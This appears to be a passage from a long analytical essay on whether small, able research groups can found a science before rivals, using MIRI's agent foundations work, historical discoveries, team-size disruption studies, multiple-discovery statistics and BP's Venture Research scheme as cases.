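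*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a solution based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 75 percent probability. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps producing proofs.

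Traders try to make money from the reasoner's mistakes. A trader's net worth on any day is the value of its cash and shares, which depends on which statements turn out to be true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and, for each day, all outcomes that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose a strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

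Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 by then, and every share is worth $1 from that day on. After 1,000 days the trader has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and the profit keeps growing forever. This reasoner fails the criterion. To meet it, the reasoner must move the price towards $1.

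Statements about the market itself are hard to price. For example, traders should buy the statement "my price is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. If a trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do nothing at some price in between. Their algorithm finds such prices for a combination of traders, and adds more traders to the combination every day.

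A logical inductor, which is any reasoner that meets the criterion, can become confident in mathematical claims before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove that it always will, and it runs for longer and longer as its input grows. Running the program would prove each case but might take years. A logical inductor learns the pattern from early cases and becomes confident about later ones long before the program finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If the digits of π really are hard to predict, the inductor settles on a probability of about 10 percent that any given distant digit is a 7.

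Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties people had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more followed. One of the ten is self-trust, meaning that the reasoner learns to expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the reasoner learns it from experience and does not have to prove it. A single simple requirement implying so many others is usually a good sign that someone has found the right concept.

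Some of the five remaining properties matter a great deal in practice, and one of the five cannot be combined with two that the algorithm already has. The algorithm is also very inefficient, and it can't choose which questions are worth thinking about. Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes. A logical inductor could believe nonsense for its first billion days and still meet the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so it does not address how to give an AI good goals.

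### How outsiders received the work

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of a longer paper, appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. By then Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five earlier MIRI papers. Some reviewers found individual papers novel and impressive. Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other technical work, but Open Philanthropy called this conclusion "particularly tentative".

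Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style and distance from universities had put AI researchers off. He believed this had happened in philosophy, where the few people who had studied MIRI's decision theory closely thought it an important advance, while most of the profession ignored it. He doubted that it explained the reaction in AI, because the reviewers had understood the papers well. Researchers had also readily taken up other MIRI topics, such as how to specify human values and how to build an AI that lets people correct it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, made value alignment a central theme of his work.

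Nate Soares, who had become MIRI's executive director in 2015, replied that some small early choices are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares expected basic theory to help designers avoid such choices, much as theory by Shannon, Turing and Bayes had guided engineers. He did not claim that each open problem corresponded to a particular disaster.

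Logical induction did improve MIRI's standing. Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed the result very favourably. Logical induction is probably MIRI's best candidate for one of Shulman's two advances. But unlike Pearl's networks, it has not changed how AI researchers work, and even people who admire it as mathematics disagree about whether it helps with alignment.

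### The closed research programme

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. It was also growing quickly. In the summer of 2015, Soares (2015) announced that 263 donors had given $631,957 in MIRI's biggest fundraiser up to then. Two years later MIRI (2017) sought enough money for two years of growth, and MIRI (2018) reported that its annual spending had risen from $2.1 million to $3.5 million.

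In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep new results to itself by default. It worried that some might help others build dangerous AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to follow ideas without stopping to explain each one to outsiders or ask whether it was safe to publish.

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push that began in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was writing about this newer programme, though people sometimes quote the phrase as a verdict on all of MIRI's research. The agent foundations team continued at the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

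Because the programme was secret, outsiders don't know how many separate ideas MIRI tried, how far each one got or what went wrong. GCHQ's secrecy hid a success for 24 years, and people have even less reason to publish a failure. MIRI did announce that the programme had failed, so anyone counting failed groups can at least include MIRI.

### From theory to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could not see a way out "through hard work alone". Some of MIRI's staff were then surprised by how capable the models behind ChatGPT were, and by how seriously politicians and the public took warnings about AI. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, a change it explained in January 2024. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build the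 legal and technical means to do so later.

MIRI (2024) said at the end of that year that it had made the change because alignment research, at MIRI and everywhere else, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Not everyone on the staff agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart argued in a note to the January update that research was still what MIRI could do better than others, and that it should do more experiments and more technical work on safety standards.

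The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more doubtful that such work could produce enough in the time available. Of the five people who developed logical induction, Jessica Taylor left MIRI in 2017, Andrew Critch moved to a research centre at Berkeley, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen began working on ways to increase human intelligence. Scott Garrabrant stayed until the team left. While there, he developed finite factored sets, an alternative to part of Pearl's theory of cause and effect. Soares, the fifth, became MIRI's president. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that calls for a halt to the development of superhuman AI.

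MIRI (2025) described an organisation with two teams, one for communications, with about seven people, and one for governance. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. Its spending over the whole period shows that the change of direction did not come from a shortage of money:

| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Agent foundations; the new research push begins |
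| 2018 | $3.5 million | Research push, now closed by default |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Last year of the push; MIRI's largest team |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Policy and communications |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (estimated) | Policy and communications, including the book |
| 2026 | $8 million (budgeted) | Policy and communications |

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together, these donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

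### Was the plan a mistake?

Wei Dai argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that MIRI's 2013 plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. In Wei Dai's view, a small team could never have been confident that it had found every hidden problem, so it would have had to either never switch its AI on or do so recklessly. Success would also have given a few people power over the world, which most people would not have agreed to. Wei Dai adds that the plan encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

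One respondent defends the plan in a reply they describe as about a quarter devil's advocacy. They argue that any organisation that builds such an AI will face hidden problems and hold too much power, so these objections don't show that MIRI would have been worse than the alternatives. They also doubt that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, since the founders chose a completely different technical approach. MIRI's public warnings may well have drawn people into the field, but MIRI could have given them without trying to build anything.

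In another reply, someone who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years questions whether building a Friendly AI was ever the main plan. He remembers them mostly trying to make technical progress, create a wider research field and help important people make better decisions, though he allows that the secret years may have been different. The 2013 conversation with Karnofsky supports Wei Dai's account of what Yudkowsky intended then, but MIRI's aims seem to have shifted. One participant recalls that around 2016 MIRI gave up the idea of an AI that would look after humanity's whole future, in favour of a limited one that would make the world safe for long enough to solve the remaining problems.

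People who know the work well still disagree about its value. During the fundraiser at the end of 2025, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations team a clear success and said its ideas had become basic to how people discuss AI agents. The same employee said a later, larger research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. An early contributor to agent foundations sees little connection between the subject and the AI systems companies are now building, and values it mainly as enjoyable mathematics and philosophy.

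### A low base rate or too small a test

MIRI was a small dedicated group, and much larger organisations were working towards the kind of AI it feared. It did not produce the theory it wanted, and its results have not visibly changed how those organisations build AI. One explanation is that Shulman and the other sceptics were right that teams trying to found a whole science before a deadline nearly always fail. On this view, MIRI's people were very able, but not exceptional enough to justify expecting a different outcome.

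A single failure is weak evidence that the chance of success was very low. Suppose that in 2013 someone thought it equally likely that a group like MIRI had a 1 percent chance or a 10 percent chance. Failure was likely either way, so it would favor the 1 percent estimate by only 52 to 48. The failure is stronger evidence against a "medium" probability. If the alternative had been 50 percent, it would move the odds from even to about two to one in favor of 1 percent. The lack of two advances on the scale of Pearl's is better evidence, because a group with a good chance of finishing the theory should have made those along the way.

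The other explanation is that hardly anyone has tried. A commenter on the 2024 strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever worked out an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to the able physicists of the late nineteenth century who spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed carrier of light, and who all had the same wrong idea about space and time. In such cases, progress can come suddenly when someone starts from different assumptions.

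MIRI's spending supports this view. It spent about $20 million from 2017 to 2020, roughly a tenth of the cost of Cyc, and only part of that went to theory. But MIRI's 10 to 20 people were not a small group compared with those that succeeded, such as Watson and Crick or the three people at GCHQ. Those groups had much more definite questions and could soon tell whether an answer worked. If the real problem was that MIRI's researchers shared the same assumptions, a larger MIRI would not have helped much, and the remedy would be several independent groups.

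More time might have helped. Yudkowsky himself thought the work was probably highly serial, which counted against the plan because MIRI did not begin full-time research until a year after Hinton's students had won the ImageNet contest. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI matched people in general ability. By June 2026 MIRI had more money than ever and was spending most of it on trying to slow AI development.

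## What the cases share, and what large samples show

The cases include twelve directly comparable attempts. Most entries for lead are estimates because they depend on when someone else would probably have reached the same result.

| Attempt | Group | Rival effort | Years | Lead | Outside data or tools | Theory before practice? | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | Einstein and a few helpers | A few theorists, then Hilbert | 1907–1915 | Months over Hilbert; years without Einstein's earlier work | Riemann's geometry, Mercury's orbit | Yes | Yes |
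| Unified field theory | Einstein and one or two assistants at a time | Quantum physicists, with a different aim | c. 1919–1955 | None | Existing geometries, no guiding measurement | No technology | No |
| Hilbert's programme | Fewer than ten people | Brouwer, Russell | 1917–1931 | None on the main goal | Formal logic | Yes, for computers | No |
| Mutation in bacteria | Luria and Delbrück | Bacteriologists and geneticists | 1941–1943 | Perhaps a few years | Very little | Yes | Yes |
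| Structure of DNA | Watson and Crick | King's College London, Pauling | 1951–1953 | Months to two years | X-ray data from King's, Chargaff's ratios | Yes | Yes |
| Public-key cryptography, published | Six people at three universities | State agencies | 1974–1977 | A few years at most, and behind GCHQ | Number theory | Yes | Yes, without a proof of security |
| Public-key cryptography, secret | Three people at GCHQ | None they knew of | 1970–1976 | About 3½ years over RSA | A 1944 telephone report, number theory | Yes | Yes, with little visible use |
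| Cyc | Dozens of staff | The rest of AI | 1984–2023 | None | Mostly its own staff's labour | No | No |
| Neural networks | A few dozen researchers | Mainstream machine learning | 2004–2012 | A year or two | ImageNet, graphics cards | No | Partly |
| Fermat and Poincaré | Wiles, later with Taylor; Perelman | Few who tried | 1986–1994; up to 2003 | Unknown | Ribet's theorem; Hamilton's Ricci flow | No technology | Yes |
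| AI proofs of 2026 | One to four people with a model | Other users and the AI companies | Days to a year | Hours to months | Models that cost billions to build | No technology | Yes, where people reported a result |
| MIRI's research | 10 to 20 people | AI companies | 2013–2020 | None | Existing logic and probability theory | No | No |

### What separates the successes

Eight of the twelve reached their goal at least in part, but that share mostly reflects which attempts people remember. The differences between the eight and the other four are more informative.

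The successful and failed groups were similar in size. Einstein had about as many helpers when he failed as when he succeeded, and the Canadian neural network programme was larger than Hilbert's group or MIRI. Talent doesn't separate them either, since Einstein and Hilbert are both among the failures. Lenat and MIRI worked apart from the mainstream, but so did Wiles, Perelman and Merkle, who succeeded. The failures lasted longest, at more than 30 years for Einstein and 39 for Lenat, partly because a project usually ends when it succeeds.

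The scope of the goal better separates the successes from the failures. Most of the successful groups had a question that fits in a sentence, such as what shape DNA has or how two strangers can agree on a secret key. All four failures were attempts to settle a whole subject: the forces of nature as physicists then knew them, the foundations of mathematics, common sense, and the design of safe AI. General relativity fits this pattern less neatly because it replaced the whole theory of gravity. But by 1912 Einstein had reduced the problem to finding one set of equations and could list the conditions they had to meet.

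Successful groups could also usually tell when an answer was wrong. Franklin rejected Watson and Crick's first model as soon as she saw it. But people who have a test don't always act on its result. Einstein kept a theory in 1913 that failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and Lenat's team wrote down in 1985 what would count as a warning sign, then continued when it appeared.

Nearly every success also relied on something that other people had made for other purposes, such as Riemann's geometry or gaming graphics cards. The failed groups borrowed too, but what they most needed often did not exist yet. Nobody had identified the weak nuclear force when Einstein started on unification, and in 1984 there was no web full of text for Lenat's program to learn from.

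These patterns come from twelve well-known cases with known outcomes, and anyone who looks for differences in so small a set will find some. The features that are easier to check on larger samples are team size, the length of the lead, and whether theory came before practice.

### Do small teams disrupt more?

Researchers who study citations have compared small and large teams across tens of millions of papers. Their usual measure is the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. It asks whether later authors cite a paper, F, instead of the older work in its reference list or together with it:

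disruption = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

- N_F is the number of later papers that cite F but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both F and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not F.

The index is 1 if later papers cite F but never its predecessors, as though F had made them unnecessary. It is −1 if later papers cite F and its predecessors only together. Researchers call papers with negative scores developmental, because they extend earlier work.

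Suppose ten later papers cite F or its two references. Five cite only F, two cite F and a reference, and three cite a reference but not F. The index is (5 − 2)/(5 + 2 + 3) = 0.3, so F is mildly disruptive.

Wu and colleagues calculated the index for scientific papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their 2017 draft covered more than 50 million works, and their 2019 paper in *Nature* covered 65 million. In all three fields, disruption fell as teams grew. According to the draft, a single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5 percent. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for topic. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. However, small teams that acknowledged money from large government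 agencies were no more disruptive than large teams.

This became one of the best-known findings about scientific teams, but critics soon questioned the index. In 2024 Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli adjusted for the number of references and citations and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. They counted only citations from the first five years after publication. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu reproduced that result, but when they counted ten years or more of citations, small teams were again more disruptive. They argued that people take longer to notice small teams' work.

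Huang and Xie made a more serious criticism in October 2026. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), they argue that the small teams' advantage is largely an artefact of reference lists, which tend to be longer when a paper has more authors. Extending the example above shows how a longer list can lower the index. Suppose F also cites a popular handbook. Two of the five papers that cited only F also cite the handbook, and ten other papers cite the handbook but not F. Now N_F is 3, N_B is 4 and N_R is 13, so the index drops from 0.3 to (3 − 4)/20 = −0.05, even though F contains the same discovery and the same seven papers cite it.

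Huang and Xie used 47.1 million of about 60 million papers in their main analysis. Like Wu and colleagues, they found that the index falls as teams grow. But when they randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until the lists were as short as those of single authors, the index rose with team size. Longer lists also lowered the index in artificial citation networks, which they had scrambled to remove any real disruption. They do not claim that adding authors causes disruption, since larger teams may also choose different topics or have more money.

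They also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the scores. This average rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the measure by comparing papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours with ordinary papers. Given a random honoured paper and a random ordinary one, the new measure scores the honoured paper higher 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the honour. The standard index does so 26 to 79 percent of the time.

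Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. One of their examples is a 1995 paper that helped Wolfgang Ketterle win a Nobel Prize. A rival team had just cooled rubidium gas until its atoms merged into a single quantum state, called a Bose–Einstein condensate. Ketterle's team then made one from sodium that was more than a hundred times larger. Physicists usually cite the two papers together, so the standard index scores Ketterle's as developmental, at −0.55. The new measure gives it +0.61 because it counts little-known papers about magnetic and optical traps as heavily as the rubidium paper.

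The problem is general because, against a single reference, a paper scores below zero only if more than half of the papers that cite it also cite that reference. This is impossible when the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the paper, so a famous paper scores well against all its obscure references, whatever it contributed. The standard index classifies 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers as developmental, while the new measure classifies 106 of those as disruptive. Prizewinning papers have many citations and would tend to score well even if they had disrupted nothing, which weakens Huang and Xie's test.

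Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equally long reference lists among 9.4 million journal articles. Papers with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the most developmental 5 percent. This supports the view that large teams often consolidate earlier work. But it leaves open whether small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers, because large teams' papers could be more extreme in both directions. Huang and Xie find that the standard index falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 entries, whereas Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend among teams of the same size.

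Both sides accept that the standard index falls as teams grow and that larger teams cite more work. They disagree about what the index measures, and prizes can't settle the question because they may reward either kind of advance. The claim that small teams are the main source of new directions is much less secure than it seemed in 2019. Huang and Xie's opposite claim is also insecure because it depends on a measure with a serious flaw of its own and on a test that alters the data. Even on that measure, the gap between single authors and the largest teams is only 0.06.

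Settling the dispute would help someone planning a small research group only a little. The number of authors on a paper is a poor guide to the size of the programme behind it. Cocks wrote his encryption note alone, but he worked inside an agency with thousands of employees. The ImageNet paper had three authors, but they belonged to a wider programme and relied on a data set that tens of thousands of online workers had helped to make. Citation records also leave out groups that published nothing, so even a perfect index could not measure how often small groups succeed.

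### How long a lead lasts

Most of the leads in the table that can be estimated are a few years or less. This agrees with older research on multiple discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telephone and evolution by natural selection. They thought this showed that inventions become nearly inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts, as the steamboat did once people had boats and steam engines.

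In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries with a single finder need explaining. Scientists often drop their work when they learn that someone else has published the same result, which leaves many discoveries with only one known finder. Merton still thought talent mattered. He and Elinor Barber found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with about thirty other people in all. In Merton's view, a genius does the work of many good scientists and does it sooner, but those scientists would eventually have made the same discoveries.

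That is fairly encouraging for a small and very able group in a race, if "sooner" is soon enough. In Merton and Barber's data, the gap between discoverers seems to vary widely. It was within a year for about a fifth of the 264 multiple discoveries they studied, and ten years or more for about a third.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton offered a different explanation in the late 1970s, in which multiple discoveries happen largely by chance. If many people try to make a discovery and each has a small, independent chance of success, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution:

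P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

Here P(k) is the probability that exactly k people make the discovery, and μ is the average number of people who make each possible discovery. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already shown in 1963 that μ = 1 roughly matches Merton's counts. The table uses μ = 1 for 1,000 possible discoveries.

| Independent finders | Merton's list | Poisson model, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
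| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The model fits well for discoveries with up to four finders and poorly for those with more, perhaps because a few famous problems attract far more people than others. In the model, somebody makes 632 of the 1,000 possible discoveries, and 368 of those 632 have only one finder. So multiple discoveries can be common even though most discoveries have a single finder and none is inevitable.

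The odds look worse to a group that has just found something. The model has 1,000 successful finders, counting everyone who shares a discovery, and only 368 of them made their discovery alone. So a successful group should expect about a 63 percent chance that someone else will independently find the same thing. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody can count the discoveries that no one made, and one publication can stop several rivals, so real attempts are not independent.

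Historians also disagree about what counts as the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn studied twelve people who came close to the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850, and concluded that no two of them had said quite the same thing. If he was right, lists of multiple discoveries exaggerate how replaceable each discoverer was.

More recent researchers have studied scooping, in which someone else publishes a scientist's result first. In a survey that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, 46 percent of about 1,700 academic scientists said this had happened to them once or twice, and another 16 percent said more often. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein later used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit protein structures, usually before they become public. They used the deposit dates to identify cases where two teams had independently worked out the same structure. The team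 that came second received about a fifth fewer citations, a smaller penalty than many biologists expected. But several laboratories can easily choose the same protein, so these races are probably closer than races to find a new concept.

AI seems to be making some leads even shorter, because many people can now put the same question to equally capable models. When Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day, Aaronson noticed that the techniques also looked similar. Both proofs use a kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, the method behind Gödel's first theorem. Coincidences still happen without much help from language models. On 8 September, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) pointed out that three other researchers had just released independent work on the related Euler equations. They used a neural network to find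 a promising candidate for a flow that breaks down, but had not proved that it does.

The best evidence for long leads comes from discoveries that nobody else seems to have been close to making. General relativity is a strong candidate, if one discounts Hilbert, who had learned the approach from Einstein. Another is the discovery that the Earth is round. As far as historians know, only the ancient Greeks worked this out, and most Chinese scholars did not accept it until Jesuit missionaries brought it to them about two thousand years later.

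Some candidates are weaker than they first appear. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. But Wegener was not the first to propose it, since the American geologist Frank Taylor had published a similar theory in 1910.

One can measure a lead directly when a discovery stayed hidden or ignored, because other people had to make it again. Mendel's lead was 34 years. Henry Cavendish found in 1781 that electric current grows in proportion to voltage but never published it, and Georg Ohm announced the same law 46 years later. In the 1940s Barbara McClintock concluded from her work on maize that some genes move around the chromosomes. Most geneticists did not believe her until others found mobile genes in bacteria about twenty years later. Cocks's lead at GCHQ was much shorter.

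These cases show that leads of several decades do occur, but the leads were of little use to anyone. This is because when people take up a discovery at once, nobody needs to make it again, and historians can only guess how long a second discovery would have taken. So the longest leads on record come mostly from people whose results had little effect at the time. A group that needs other people to use its theory should not expect a lead like Mendel's.

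### Whether theory comes before the technology

A group whose theory has to be ready before engineers build the thing it describes must be ahead of those engineers as well as other theorists. In the 2013 thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a commenter argued that engineers usually succeed before the theory is ready. The commenter expected practical people to "plough ahead and get practical results without the benefit of that research", and gave several examples from mathematics and computing. We can now check how those examples turned out.

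One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The commenter expected engineers to simulate large flows directly, following every eddy, before mathematicians proved that the equations always have smooth solutions. No such proof is possible, because OpenAI's September result is a counterexample. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question had been open for about 90 years. The official problem has four versions, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI settled the two that amount to a disproof. Its agents worked for about 88 hours and used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

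OpenAI's example uses a smooth outside force to drive the fluid, which leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. By 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved that it can, as Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A week later, Lei and Ren (2026) published a shorter construction of OpenAI's kind of flow in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*.

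The commenter's claim about the order was probably wrong if taken literally. Mathematicians now know whether smooth solutions always exist, but simulating every eddy around an airliner in flight still takes far too much computation. The broader point holds, though, because aircraft designers and weather forecasters relied on approximate simulations for decades without that answer.

The commenter was right about P versus NP, which was still open in late November 2026. The question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Banks and shops have relied for decades on codes that a fast method for solving such problems would break. Aaronson was 96 percent confident that P and NP differ. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI models had already made discoveries too dangerous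 to publish.

The commenter also gave provably secure encryption as an example. Someone replied that proving encryption secure is even harder than proving that P and NP differ, because if they are equal then almost no encryption is secure. Others mentioned the one-time pad, a cipher that is provably secure but needs a shared secret key as long as the message. It therefore can't replace public-key cryptography, which still relies on unproved assumptions.

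The last example was the compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Programmers had used compilers since the 1950s, but a realistic one with a computer-checked proof of correctness did not appear until the 2000s.

The commenter chose examples that fit the argument, and others are easy to find on both sides. The steam engine was more than a century old when Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, long before anyone knew what a virus was. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still do not fully understand how they work. In other cases, theory came first. James Clerk Maxwell's equations led Heinrich Hertz to radio waves more than twenty years later, and Turing described his universal machine about twelve years before engineers ran the first program stored in a computer's memory.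 Einstein described the process behind the laser in 1917, and Theodore Maiman built one in 1960.

Two American studies from the 1960s tried to measure how much technology depends on earlier science, and they reached almost opposite conclusions. In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense traced about 700 research contributions to twenty weapons systems. It classed 9 percent of them as science and 0.3 percent as basic research with no practical aim. The National Science Foundation then paid for a study of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. That study attributed about 70 percent of the key steps to research done with no particular use in mind.

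Each agency got an answer that suited it, but the studies also covered different periods. Project Hindsight went back about twenty years, and the other study about fifty. Basic theory often takes longer than twenty years to reach a product, so a study covering a short period misses most of it. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used a much larger sample of 4.8 million American patents. They connected 61 percent of these to a scientific paper through a chain of citations, typically with two to four steps. This shows that most patented inventions build on science at least indirectly, but the paper at the end of a chain may contain a measurement or a method and no theory.

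These figures don't give the share of technologies for which theory came first, but the individual cases suggest when to expect it. Engineers can get ahead of theory if a crude version of the device already works a little, because they can improve it by trial and error. Early steam engines wasted nearly all their fuel, but they pumped water out of mines, and each improvement saved money. Neural networks developed in much the same way. Even a poor network recognises some digits, so researchers could keep the changes that lowered its error rate without knowing why they helped.

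Nuclear reactors were different. Enrico Fermi's team had to measure and calculate how neutrons behave before it started the first reactor in December 1942, because the chain reaction dies out in a pile of uranium that is too small and can run out of control in one that is too large. Physicists had also discovered in 1939 that a small share of the neutrons from fission are released seconds late. These neutrons slow the growth of the reaction enough for an operator to control it with movable rods, so Fermi's team knew how to control the reactor before building it.

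## Can success be picked in advance? Funded cohorts and forecasts

Unlike citation records, a funder's list of grants includes groups that never published, because the funder chooses groups before knowing their results. A few funders have deliberately backed small groups with radical aims, so one can calculate what share of those groups succeeded. Researchers have also tested whether experts or language models can predict at the start which work will succeed.

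### Venture Research at BP

From 1980 the physicist Donald Braben ran Venture Research, a scheme at the oil company BP for scientists whose ideas ordinary funders would probably turn down. Applicants sent at most one page, or telephoned. According to RAND's *Venture Research*, a summary of Braben's own books, his team judged that about a tenth of the proposals might be transformative and invited those applicants to discuss them in person. The discussions could take many sessions and covered what the applicants really wanted to achieve and why reviewers might object.

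*Book review scientific freedom by Don Braben* reports that successful applicants got three years of support with no required reports or real deadlines, at an average cost of less than £100,000 a year per project. When the funding ended, Braben asked mainly whether what they wanted to do was still challenging. About half needed a second term, and half of those needed a third.

*Searching for credible heretics* (Braben 2018) reports totals of about 10,000 proposals, 37 funded projects and £20 million over 13 years. By Braben's count, at least 16 of the 37 projects, or 43 percent, radically changed how people think about an important subject.

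Other accounts give different figures. Leake (2015), in *Innovative Science*, reproduces a letter to *The Times* in which Braben and 49 others claimed at least 14 major discoveries from 37 groups, or 38 percent. The book review reports 14 from 26 groups, or 54 percent. The Scientist's *Grants without peer review?* also gives 26 projects. But Hill, in *Venture research and diversity*, counted 26 researchers behind the 13 discoveries on Braben's list, so someone may have confused researchers with projects.

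Even 38 percent would be a remarkably high success rate for radical science. But Braben chose the groups with two colleagues and then judged the successes himself. The letter's signatories include the scheme's former deputy director and at least six scientists whose discoveries are on Braben's list.

The results on the list also vary in how widely they have been accepted. It includes Herbert Huppert and Steve Sparks, who helped make the flow of magma and other geological fluids a subject of its own. It also credits Stan Clough and Tony Horsewill with solving the problem of how the everyday world emerges from quantum physics, using new theories of relativity and quantum mechanics. Physicists still argue about that problem, and most have not adopted those theories.

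For at least one of the sounder discoveries, one group was only slightly ahead of another. Jeff Kimble is on the list for pioneering squeezed light, in which one property of the light fluctuates less than usual and another fluctuates more. A team at Bell Labs had reported it in 1985, about a year before Kimble's group did.

The letter's signatories said that peer reviewers had already rejected all of the 37 groups except possibly one. That shows reviewers can miss good work, but not how often they do, because they had presumably rejected many of the other applicants too. Nobody seems to have followed the roughly 9,960 proposals that Braben's team turned down. If none of them succeeded, the team chose extremely well. If 1 percent did, the team missed about 100 successes and picked only 16.

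University College London started a smaller version in 2008. By 2018 Braben's team there had considered about 50 proposals and funded one, by the biochemist Nick Lane, for £150,000. Lane later raised about £1.5 million from other funders. This shows that they valued his work, which is much easier to achieve than founding a subject.

Hill thinks a small scheme of this kind could be useful, but worries that interviews by three people invite bias. Hill could find only two women's names among the 26 researchers. The method also depends heavily on the interviewer, and Braben may have been unusually good at it. If so, other funders would be unlikely to match his results.

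### Longer grants in the life sciences

Braben's scheme had no comparison group. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso built one for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). HHMI, an American charity, funds biomedical scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Most of their colleagues depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. According to MIT News, NIH grants last three to five years, have more specific aims and end at once if the agency does not renew them.

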